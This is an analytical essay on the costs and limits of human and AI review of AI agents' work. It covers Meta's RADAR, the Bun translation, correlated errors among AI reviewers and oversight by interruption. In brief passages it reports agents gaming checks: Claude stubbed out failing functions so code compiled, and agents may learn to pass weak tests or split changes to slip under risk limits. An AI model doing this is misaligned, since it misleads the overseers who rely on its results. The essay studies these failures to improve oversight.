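Here p is the chance that the piece contains an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss that catching it prevents, and c is the cost of the review, including the cost of the delay.

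Suppose an agent pays a company's bills and makes a mistake in 2% of them. Reviewing a payment costs $10 and catches half of the mistakes. If a mistake would cost the company $500, a review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5 on average, less than the $10 it costs. If a mistake would cost $50,000, a review saves $500 on average. Review breaks even when a mistake would cost $1,000.

The earlier threshold for approving an agent's commands, about 160 hours' worth of damage, came from the same rule.

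Reviewers also reject good work by mistake, which adds to the cost of a review. If they wrongly stop 5% of correct payments, and each mistake costs $100 in late fees and extra work, the average review costs about $4.90 more. The break-even loss rises from $1,000 to $1,490.

An average L can be misleading when a few mistakes cause most of the losses. Suppose 99 mistakes in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $200,000. The average is about $2,100, so review seems worthwhile. But if reviewers catch half of the $100 mistakes and only a tenth of the $200,000 ones, a review that costs $10 saves only $5 on average.

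The company that pays for the review may also bear only part of the loss from a mistake. If a mistake costs $5,000, customers bear nine tenths of it, and a $10 review prevents one such mistake in every 100 tasks, each review saves the company $5 on average and saves the company and its customers together $50, so the company would skip a review that is worth doing.

### An economic model of verification

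Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy on a similar comparison. For each task, they compare the cost of having an agent do it with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is:

cost to verify = w(S) × t / S

S is the checker's experience, and w(S) is the wage for that much experience. The feedback time, t, is how long it takes to find out whether the result is good, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a venture capital investment.

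Firms use agents for a task if automating it costs less than a person's wage. People can afford to verify the task if the check costs less than B, the most anyone will pay for it. By the rule above, a sensible B would be p × d × L. These two conditions divide all work into four zones. The percentages in this table are invented examples.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
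| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 30% | Runaway risk zone: 30% |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: 20% | Pure tacit zone: 20% |

The verifiable share, here 30%, is the part of all tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues conclude that this share caps the value of agents' work. They expect the runaway risk zone to grow because computing power can grow much faster than the supply of experienced people. That supply may even shrink as agents take over the routine work that trains beginners.

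The limit is an assumption of the model. Catalini and colleagues count only agents' verified work as part of the economy's productive labor, so unverified work is worthless by definition. They also subtract the harm that unverified work does, which depends on how far the agents' behavior departs from what people intended. If agents do exactly what people intended, the harm is zero, but their unverified work still adds nothing.

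In the example, agents do 60% of all tasks and people can verify half of those. If agents produce 100 pieces of work, the model counts only the 50 that people can verify. If 80% of the other 50 are sound, the model omits 40 useful pieces. The ten bad pieces would cancel out that benefit only if each did at least four times as much harm as a sound piece does good. Whether they do may depend on the task, so it needs measuring.

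The model's main indicator of risk, the "measurability gap", is also flawed. It is the share of tasks that agents can do minus the share that people can verify. In the example, the gap is 60% − 50% = 10%, although agents do 30% of all tasks without affordable verification. The gap is smaller because it subtracts the 20% of tasks, such as plumbing, that people can verify but agents can't do. Being able to check those tasks doesn't reduce the risk from agents' unverified work, such as financial forecasts.

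Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and give the correct measure, the share of tasks that agents can do but people can't verify. But in their equation for how agents drift away from what people want, they still use the net gap, which is the automatable share minus the verifiable share. If agents could do 40% of tasks, people could verify 50%, and only 20% were in both groups, the net gap would be −10%. The model would then predict no drift, even though agents would be doing a fifth of all tasks unverified. The two measures agree once agents can do every task.

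The formula for the cost to verify counts time spent waiting for a result as paid time. With a wage of $100 an hour and S equal to 10, verifying a result that becomes clear in an hour costs $10. If the result takes a year, the formula gives $87,600, even if the checker spends only an afternoon on it. Catalini and colleagues justify this by arguing that the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known. This is a reasonable way to represent risk, but it doesn't measure how much attention people have.

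The effect of experience depends on wages. If four times the experience earns eight times the wage, the more experienced checker costs twice as much per task. Beginners would then look like the better hire, because the formula doesn't include how many errors each checker misses. The model counts a task as verified if people can afford to verify it, but the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

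Still, feedback time is a useful addition to the decision rule because it affects how much damage an error does and whether anyone learns from it. We can then group the tasks that don't need careful human approval of every piece of work according to why that approval is unnecessary or impractical.

| Why the task escapes | What changes in the rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine checks the result | Few errors remain, so p is low | Proofs, translating a program |
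| A correct answer is easy to recognize | Checking is quick, so c is low | Deciphered letters |
| Mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo | L is low | Transcribed archives |
| Results arrive quickly and in large numbers | People check a sample instead of each piece | Software performance |
| Approval would take too long | Delay makes c very high | Electronic trading |

### Work that a machine can check

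Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. Catalini and colleagues point out that people can confirm a proof is correct without knowing how an AI found it. With a proof checker such as Lean, they don't have to read the proof. The author writes it in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and results already proved.

A person still has to read the theorem's statement and definitions, because if a definition is wrong, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Suppose the statement and its definitions take up 100 lines and the proof 50,000. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 17 minutes to read the statement and definitions and 139 hours to read the proof. Since Lean checks the proof, an agent could make it ten times as long without adding to what a person has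 to read.

Most software has no such proof, but the translation of Bun into Rust had an unusually good substitute. The agents were copying a working program of 535,496 lines, so the right behavior was already known. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions. The test suite had 60,624 tests on one Linux system.

At first, none of the translated code worked. The compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents used these reports to decide what to fix. They then worked through the failing tests in the same way. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner often corrected the agents' instructions, but no one had to approve each repair.

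Agents can pass a test without doing the job, because the test may not check everything the job requires. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the functions causing errors with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled but didn't do what it was supposed to. Sumner stopped this by changing the instructions for the AI reviewers. Before merging the translation, Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running and hadn't been skipped.

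The finished translation had 19 regressions that no test caught. One occurred because the agents put a necessary step inside a kind of check that Rust removes from the version it builds for users, so the step ran only for developers. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from about 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached the new limit.

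Reading the translated code would have taken 280 hours, or about 15 hours for each regression found, even if the reader had caught all 19. If the reader had caught half, each would have taken about 30 hours. That could be worthwhile for software that controls aircraft, but probably not for a program whose developers can send out a fix within days.

Further automated testing required less human review. After the merge, the team used a program that generates unusual inputs and checks for failures. It ran 100 billion tests on the parts of Bun that read code and data files, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. People had to review only those fixes.

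### Answers that are easy to recognize

In 1809, Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, sent Marshal Marmont a coded letter that went unread for more than two centuries. According to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, the engineer Carter Church gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of the letter, and the model deciphered it in six hours. Church called the solution "mechanically testable" because a wrong key would almost certainly not produce coherent text that also fit the history.

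Church still spent some evenings checking the result and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). Checking may have taken as long as the AI's work, but deciphering the letter by hand could have taken weeks. Church also needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period, because recognizing a solution took much less skill than finding one.

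The solution to a cipher is much easier to confirm when the message is long. Suppose a cipher has a trillion possible keys. If a wrong key has one chance in a billion billion of turning a long letter into sensible French, there is only about a one in a million chance that even one wrong key will do so. If a wrong key has one chance in a million of turning a short note into sensible French, about a million wrong keys will do so, and nobody can tell from the text alone which solution is right.

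Even within codebreaking, some answers are easy to recognize, while others would leave experts arguing. Láng's *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* classifies ciphers by whether anyone can confirm a proposed solution. A researcher writing for Vals AI told a model to avoid unsolved ciphers that could support many plausible answers, and suspects that many historical ciphers are of this kind.

Many everyday tasks have results that are easy to check. If an agent finds a lost file, opens a locked spreadsheet or repairs a program that wouldn't start, its user can see at once that it succeeded. But the user may not see what else the agent did along the way, such as deleting another file.

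### Mistakes that cost little

Historians are using AI to transcribe 14,600 pages of Latin from the medieval archives of Notre-Dame cathedral. The Straits Times reports that the AI recognizes between 88% and 94% of characters correctly. On a page of 2,000 characters, that leaves 120 to 240 mistakes, which would be unacceptable in a contract.

Correcting every page would take more than 2,400 hours at ten minutes a page. At the same speed, correcting all ten million pages in a project to transcribe Hebrew manuscripts would take one person more than 800 years. But a historian looking for a particular person can search the uncorrected text and check the original pages that come up. The amount of checking then depends on how many pages historians rely on, not on how many the AI transcribes.

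A transcription with these mistakes may need no correction for some questions and a great deal for others. If the mistakes are spread evenly, an exact search for a seven-letter name will find only 41% to 65% of its appearances. A historian who finds the name can easily confirm it, but one who finds nothing can't conclude that the archive never mentions that person.

Mistakes can also do little harm because they are easy to undo. Sumner merged the translated version of Bun before he felt confident enough to release it. Most users were still running the old version and the developers could return to it, so a mistake at that stage meant more work for the developers. Separating the merge from the release made L small for the decision to merge a million lines, and postponed the riskier decision to release them until there was more evidence.

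An error is easy to undo only if somebody notices it in time. Restoring a deleted file from a backup takes a minute today but may be impossible once the company has replaced the backup. The loss includes both the work of repair and any damage the error does before someone notices it, so the time it takes to notice an error matters even for reversible actions.

### Large numbers and quick results

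If agents do many similar tasks and the results arrive soon, people can check a sample and estimate the error rate. To estimate a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, they need to check about 750 randomly chosen pieces, whether the agents produced 100,000 or ten million. At ten minutes per piece, the audit takes 125 hours, so agents can produce a hundred times as much without taking more of the auditors' time.

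Auditing work after it goes out avoids the cap on output because no individual piece has to wait for review. But the agents' usual errors get through, and new problems continue until somebody notices them. Suppose agents handle 1,000 insurance claims a day and a faulty update raises their error rate from 2% to 10%. The update causes 80 extra errors if somebody notices the problem after a day, and 29,200 if it takes a year.

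Sometimes the results need no human checking. In June 2026, Anthropic began shipping a version of Claude Code that runs on the translated Bun. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun inside his copy, which supports Sumner's account. Sumner reports that the typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, based on data from users' computers. If it had doubled, the developers would presumably have noticed quickly and could have gone back to the old version.

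But the median startup time wouldn't reveal a fault that deleted the files of one user in every 100,000. An audit of 750 pieces would have less than a 1% chance of including an error that rare. Statistical checks therefore work best when the worst possible error isn't much worse than the average one. They also require the audited work to resemble the rest, which it may stop doing when a company changes its model or gives its agents a new kind of task.

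### Actions too fast to approve

Electronic trading moves too fast for people to approve each order, so they approve the trading program and its limits in advance. If those limits fail, the losses can be enormous, as they were for the trading firm Knight Capital on August 1, 2012.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what went wrong. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market. A technician missed one server, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once turned on that function. When the market opened, the missed server began sending orders and could not detect when it had bought or sold enough.

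In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended bets that other stocks would fall. It lost more than $460 million. (Knight agreed to a settlement without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings.)

Knight had people on the loop. Senior staff saw positions building up in one account when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits the trades were supposed to stay within, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

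An automatic stop would have helped far more than asking people to watch more closely. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades collected, but nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it, and the unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. The SEC's rules already required firms to have automatic controls that block orders above a set limit. People can take as long as they need to choose a limit, and software can then enforce it in milliseconds.

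Human approval would also have been useful before trading began. Knight didn't require a second technician to check that all eight servers had the new code. Suppose such a check cost $100 and had a 50% chance of catching the error. It would be worth paying for even if only one installation in 2.3 million would otherwise cause a loss as large as Knight's $460 million.

Knight's program followed fixed instructions, so its behavior was easier to test in advance than an AI agent's. Companies that let agents act at high speed therefore have even more reason than Knight did to limit what the agents can spend, delete or send. Automatic limits restrict the damage even if nobody predicted the mistake, but an agent can still do a lot of harm within a badly chosen limit.

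### Reading mammograms

In breast screening, radiologists read huge numbers of similar images, and hospitals eventually find out who had cancer, so researchers can measure how well AI reads the images. But a missed cancer may go undetected for years, and the woman may die because she was treated late.

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the UK. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites in which AI replaces the second reader. One radiologist still reads each scan, so AI can cut the reading by at most about half. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

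In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI read the mammograms first. Blackstone (2026) reports in *AI Reads First* that radiologists had 44% fewer exams to read and that screening found 29% more cancers, with no more false alarms. If two people normally read each scan, 44% is close to the largest reduction possible while keeping one human reader for every woman. The result is strong evidence that a second human reading is often unnecessary, but it doesn't show what would happen without the first.

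Radiologists disagree about which work to hand over to AI. Blackstone describes two who want it to do their paperwork and leave scan reading to people. Blackstone replies that AI could do the most good by reading scans, because that is where people miss cancers. The Swedish results support Blackstone's case for having AI read scans, but they don't support letting it read alone.

The decision rule may explain why removing the last reader is much harder to justify. Suppose AI picks out the scans least likely to show cancer, having a radiologist read each one costs $10, and finding a cancer that the AI missed is worth $1 million. Human reading is then worthwhile if it finds more than one extra cancer per 100,000 scans. At that rate, even a trial with 700,000 such scans would be expected to find only about seven extra cancers, too few for a precise estimate.

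Treatment costs alone give a lower value. Blackstone puts the cost of care in the first two years at about $97,000 for an insured American woman with early-stage cancer and $183,000 for one whose cancer has spread widely. If each missed cancer would otherwise reach that late stage, finding one extra cancer in 10,000 scans would save an average of $8.60 per scan. Most missed cancers probably wouldn't get that far before the next screening. But the figure leaves out the harm to the woman, and preventing that harm is the main reason for screening.

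### Work that still needs a person's judgment

Business strategy, economic policy and long-term investment have very slow feedback. Catalini and colleagues argue that such work is dangerous because an agent can easily appear to succeed. It might raise profits this quarter by cutting maintenance, or make steady returns for years by taking a risk that eventually ruins the fund. Checking a sample of the agent's decisions doesn't help much, because auditors can't yet tell the good ones from the bad. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, by Seb Murray, Catalini compares these hidden risks to a debt that will come due.

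Slow feedback also makes reviewers worse. Somebody who approves loans and learns ten years later which ones failed has little chance to improve. So even if these tasks need human judgment, human approval may not be very effective, and having a person sign each decision could make people more confident in the decisions than they should be.

Irreversible acts are different because the reviewer may be able to see the problem immediately. An agent does no harm by drafting a message to a million customers, but nobody can take the message back once the agent sends it. Publishing private data and deleting the only copy of a database are also irreversible. A single approval just before such an act can prevent a large loss and takes far less work than approving every step that led to it. Companies may therefore want to sort an agent's actions by risk.

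When a goal is unclear, nobody can write down in advance what a correct result would be. A machine can check that a new logo has the right dimensions, but not whether the company's owners will want to use it for ten years. If people write a simpler test instead, an agent may learn to pass it without meeting the real goal. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an AI tutor that raises students' satisfaction by giving them answers when they would have learned more by working them out.

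For these tasks, companies should sometimes keep the work from the agent altogether, rather than review its output or let it through. The decision rule leaves out this option because it assumes that the agent will do the work. Suppose a piece of work is worth $100, but 2% of pieces contain an error that costs $50,000, and a $10 review catches only 1% of those errors. The review breaks even, since it prevents an average of $10 in losses. But each piece still causes an average loss of $990 after review, almost ten times what it is worth.

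## Can checking be sped up while people stay responsible?

A company can spend less human time on checking and still have somebody responsible for the result, like the controller who signs partly checked accounts. But people who don't understand what they accepted may not be able to explain it, or repair it when it fails. How much the responsible person still knows depends greatly on how the time is saved.

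### Sending only risky changes to people

Engineers at Meta were falling behind on code review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that in one year the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and the amount of code in each change that a person merged rose by 105.9%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and in some large groups thousands of changes were waiting for review.

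Meta built a system called RADAR that merges some changes without waiting for a human reviewer. Most changes have to pass four kinds of check, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person.

1. Eligibility. RADAR excludes open-source code and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Meta's agents work from saved sets of instructions called runbooks. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents (failures in a live service) in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected or reverted them.
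2. Risk score. A model predicts how likely each change is to cause a production incident. By default, changes from trusted runbooks must be among the safest 50%, changes from other AI sources among the safest 20%, and changes that people wrote among the safest 5%.
3. AI review. A language model reads the code. It must report a confidence of at least eight out of ten and place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code.
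4. Tests. The results of Meta's automated tests must be acceptable.

Some changes come from ordinary programs that follow fixed rules, such as one that renames a function everywhere. A person can approve such a program once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI review.

RADAR merges an agent's change after a delay, during which a person can reject it. An engineer whose own change passes can merge it at once and have a colleague review it later. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it at all.

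By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720, with a peak of 25,000 reviews in a day. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing the merged changes by hand would have taken about 55,000 hours, although some still got a later review. RADAR approves 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues don't say what share of all Meta's changes is eligible, so we can't tell how much of the company's reviewing RADAR has taken over.

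Reverts are a third as common among RADAR's changes as among others, and production incidents a fiftieth as common. But RADAR picks changes because they look safe, so they would have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. The paper illustrates the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, the unflagged changes would have less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' incident rate, even if both groups got exactly the same review. The results are good evidence that Meta can pick out changes that rarely cause trouble, but not that RADAR reviews a given change better than a person would. (Experts also examined the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the paper's wording is ambiguous.)

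Meta later relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety held up, but they give only overall rates, with no separate figure for the newly admitted changes, where any extra incidents would show up.

Adams and colleagues also report that the median change RADAR handled spent 35% less time waiting for and undergoing review than the median change people reviewed. It doesn't show that review time fell 35% across Meta or that people spent 35% less time reading. Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, so some of the difference may be because RADAR's changes were simpler. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. If the paper means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction was about 77%.

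Engineers probably understand the changes they write. When an agent writes a change, the responsible person may know only the runbook and its record, and perhaps nobody has read the code. Adams and colleagues consider this loss of shared knowledge acceptable for now, because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review, but they expect it may become less acceptable as RADAR covers more.

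Risk-based routing also works for an agent's individual actions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a classifier that blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The agent gets an explanation and can often find a safer way, so only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. These figures don't measure how well the classifier catches dangerous actions, since one that missed them all would interrupt users even less.

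### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

An AI reviewer is cheap enough to read every change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave Claude models 90 changes that agents had written to fix problems in Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were classed as wrong after stricter tests and a later recheck. At the highest of three effort settings, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30 of the 55 wrong changes and 2 of the 35 correct ones. Each review cost about 12 cents and typically took less than a minute.

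Suppose 1,000 such changes arrive and 167 are wrong, the rate that the stricter tests imply for Django. At those rejection rates, Opus would reject about 139 changes, of which 91 would be wrong. A person who read only the rejected changes would find more than half of the wrong ones by reading about a seventh of the changes. The other 76 wrong changes would get through and make up 8.8% of those accepted.

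The reviewer may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test seems to check for something the original request didn't require, so the reviewer may have been right to accept some of them.

Asking the same model again probably won't help much. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews, and none of the verdicts changed. A second model helps only if it rejects some of the wrong changes that the first accepts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both accept the same mistake:

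both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong work that the two reviewers accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The table uses these correlations for reviewers that each accept 45% of wrong changes, as Opus did.

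| Reviewers | Wrong changes that all of them accept |
| --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 45% |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 20% |
| Two from different families | 27% |
| Two from the same family | 29% |
| Two from the same family, one of which accepts only 30% | 22% |

By this calculation, a more accurate second reviewer is worth more than one from a different company. Measurements by Gorbett and colleagues are consistent with this. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true, and read the judgments from the models' internal activity. When they paired models across families, the share of false statements that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Correlations in code review may be higher or lower.

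An experiment on 116 programming problems shows how much the reviewer's ability matters (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*). When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed and corrected GPT-5.5's drafts, the share of correct solutions rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 fixed three incorrect solutions but broke 13 correct ones. Claude alone did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost. The reviewers couldn't run the code, and a reviewer that could test its corrections would presumably break fewer working programs.

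*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides some evidence for using different models to review the same work. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a stronger outside model found 56.7%, still missing more than 40%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so its advantage may have come from the outside model's greater ability rather than from combining different models.

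Larger panels of models add little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. With an average correlation of 0.39, their votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli's models are older than today's, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

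Different models can miss the same error because they all lack the same piece of knowledge. In medical coding, the code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) ran four AI reviewers five times each on a program that broke this rule, and all 20 reviews missed the error. Another program swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Gemini flagged the swap every time, while Claude's reviews all stated that the swapped figures were correct, so a second model would have helped with the fuel error but not with the diagnosis error.

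AI review is useful despite its blind spots, even when a model reviews its own work. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws and recognized 70 as vulnerable. The researchers had asked the models to look for security problems, and the test didn't measure false alarms because every piece had a flaw. AI reviewers also check things that people skip. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) quotes scientists who were impressed that AI reviewers of research papers had opened and checked the underlying code. One scientist said a human reviewer wouldn't do this.

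People usually learn something about the work from a rejection. In the Django experiment, the reason given for rejecting a wrong change was usually the defect that the stricter test had found. A person who sees only that an AI reviewer accepted a change learns almost nothing about how the change works.

### Checking only the end of a chain

Consider a data scientist who chooses a question, fetches data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the middle three steps in one run, and the data scientist would check only the report. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call such a run a chain. In their economic model, adding a step to a chain requires no extra checking but makes the chain more likely to fail. If the result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain and the person checks again, so:

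human time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Suppose a task has five steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. All five succeed together 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. Suppose also that a person needs 20 minutes to request and check an attempt, whether at one step or all five, and that failed attempts are repeated until they succeed. Checking only the finished task then takes an average of 26 minutes of the person's time, while checking each step separately takes 105 minutes.

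| Steps in the chain | Chance that all succeed | Human minutes per correct result | Human minutes per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 77% | 26 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 60% | 33 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 36% | 56 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 13% | 156 | 3.9 |

Human time per step is lowest with chains of about 20 steps, even though nearly two thirds of attempts at that length fail. Working this way makes sense only if the person notices every failure and can check a long chain as quickly as a short one.

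If a person checked each of the 20 steps separately and caught 80% of the faulty ones, about 19% of finished results would still contain a fault. With a single check at the end, 26% would contain a fault if that check also caught 80% of faulty results, but 47% would if it caught only half. An early mistake can be hard to see at the end, since a report can be clear and consistent even if the AI fetched the wrong year's sales. The data scientist could spend another 20 minutes confirming the data before the analysis starts, which would still be much quicker than checking everything.

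The saving also depends on the order of the work. If AI can do five of ten steps, a person checks once when those steps are consecutive, but five times when they alternate with steps that only a person can do. Demirer and colleagues found that AI use clusters in consecutive steps of people's jobs, which supports their account of how people use AI. However, a language model supplied the order of the steps, and the data don't show how many errors the final check caught.

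Demirer and colleagues describe the earlier steps as "beneath the awareness of the human worker". They add that a firm might replace several specialists with one person, possibly less skilled, who oversees the chain. That would save wages, but the remaining person might not be able to tell which step went wrong.

### Approving a plan, then interrupting

People can also approve an agent's plan before it starts. They then know what the agent is trying to do and roughly how, but they need another way to check that it follows the plan, such as watching it work and interrupting if it strays.

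Anthropic's study of agent autonomy from February 2026 suggests that Claude Code's users move towards this arrangement as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

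Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but users don't always interrupt because they caught a mistake. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they stepped in to correct or inform Claude in only about 3% of turns. Experienced users may also have given it harder tasks, which would need more correction. The study doesn't show how many mistakes they let pass.

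Interrupting an agent works only if a person notices the problem in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people will watch an agent closely for that long, especially if they are running several.

Claude also stops to ask questions, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This directs people's attention to what the agent is unsure about. It doesn't help when the agent is confidently wrong, as Claude was about the fuel reserves.

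Users who rely on interrupting an agent can still require approval for irreversible actions, which seem to be rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions taken through its API are irreversible. At that rate, a job with 200 actions would need one or two approvals instead of 200. Claude classified the actions, so the true share could be different, and requiring approval offers no protection when the system misclassifies an irreversible action as harmless. The person would understand the plan and the most dangerous actions, but not necessarily the finished work.

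### Samples, smaller changes and better tests

A company can also audit a random sample of the changes that a system like RADAR accepts. The audit of 750 pieces described earlier would cover 3% of the 25,000 changes that RADAR reviewed on its busiest day. Reviewers would learn what typical mistakes look like, but nothing about any particular change outside the sample.

Reviewers can find more faults per hour if software picks out suspicious work for them. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false statements that two models had both accepted. Given one false and one true statement from a familiar type of data, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious up to 82% of the time. On unfamiliar data this fell to about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Such a detector could miss new kinds of mistakes, so a company using one would still need some random checks.

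Splitting an agent's work into smaller changes can reduce how much code a person has to read, even if the total stays the same. Suppose an agent writes 400 lines, of which 20 handle payments. A person has to review all 400 if they arrive together, but if the agent submits the payment lines separately, the other 380 might qualify for automatic review. However, two changes that look harmless separately can cause a failure together, and an agent could learn to split its work to stay below a risk limit. Someone therefore still needs to understand how the changes work together.

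Better tests catch faults without anyone reading the code. Shen and colleagues found that the stricter tests rejected 18.6% of the 14,446 agent-written changes that had passed the original tests. In three small experiments, Zietsman wrote examples of correct behavior that a computer could run as tests. They caught all 15 planted bugs, including the two bugs in medicine and aviation that AI reviewers had missed. Zietsman already knew where the bugs were, so tests written in advance would do worse. But the experiments show that a test can add knowledge about the task that neither the agent nor an AI reviewer has.

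Having agents write more tests doesn't provide that knowledge. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, cites a study in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Telling them to write more tests made no significant difference. In one evaluation at Meta, where software filtered AI-generated tests before recommending them to engineers, only 25% of the generated tests covered any code that existing tests had missed.

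People who write or approve the tests know what the software must do, even if they don't know how it does it. That knowledge may be enough to accept the software, but repairing it usually requires understanding the code.

### Should people stop reviewing AI-written code?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that requiring people to review code written by agents is a dead end, because they can't keep up and, under pressure, approve code because it looks right and the tests pass. This fits what happened at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, where approvals without comments nearly tripled. But careless approval isn't inevitable, since reviewers at the 655 firms in Chen and Stratton's study wrote more comments per change after the firms began using agents.

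Monperrus's proposal is milder than its title suggests, since agents would approve most changes, including bug fixes and small features, but people would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a responsible person. Bhati also rejects having people read every line, because it limits output to what they can read, but asks what independent evidence remains if one model approves another's work. He wants the amount of checking to depend on the risk. A change to documentation would need little, while a dangerous one might need tests by both people and AI, security checks, approval from the code's owner and a trial release to a few users.

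RADAR and Monperrus would both keep people for the riskiest changes, but they differ on ordinary ones. RADAR is more cautious, because it sends a change to a person unless the change qualifies for automatic approval. The Django experiment supports this caution. It tested the kind of fixes Monperrus would leave to agents, and the best AI reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong ones. Monperrus would require several independent agents to agree, but they share some errors, which limits how much this helps. Requiring agreement would also block more good changes. If two reviewers each reject 6% of correct changes, together they could reject up to 12%.

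Yet human reviewers might not have done better. Nobody tested them on the same Django changes, but people in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the hidden defects. Monperrus also cites earlier research at Microsoft which found that code review rarely catches deep faults in a program's logic. So the case for human review as a way to find faults in routine changes is fairly weak.

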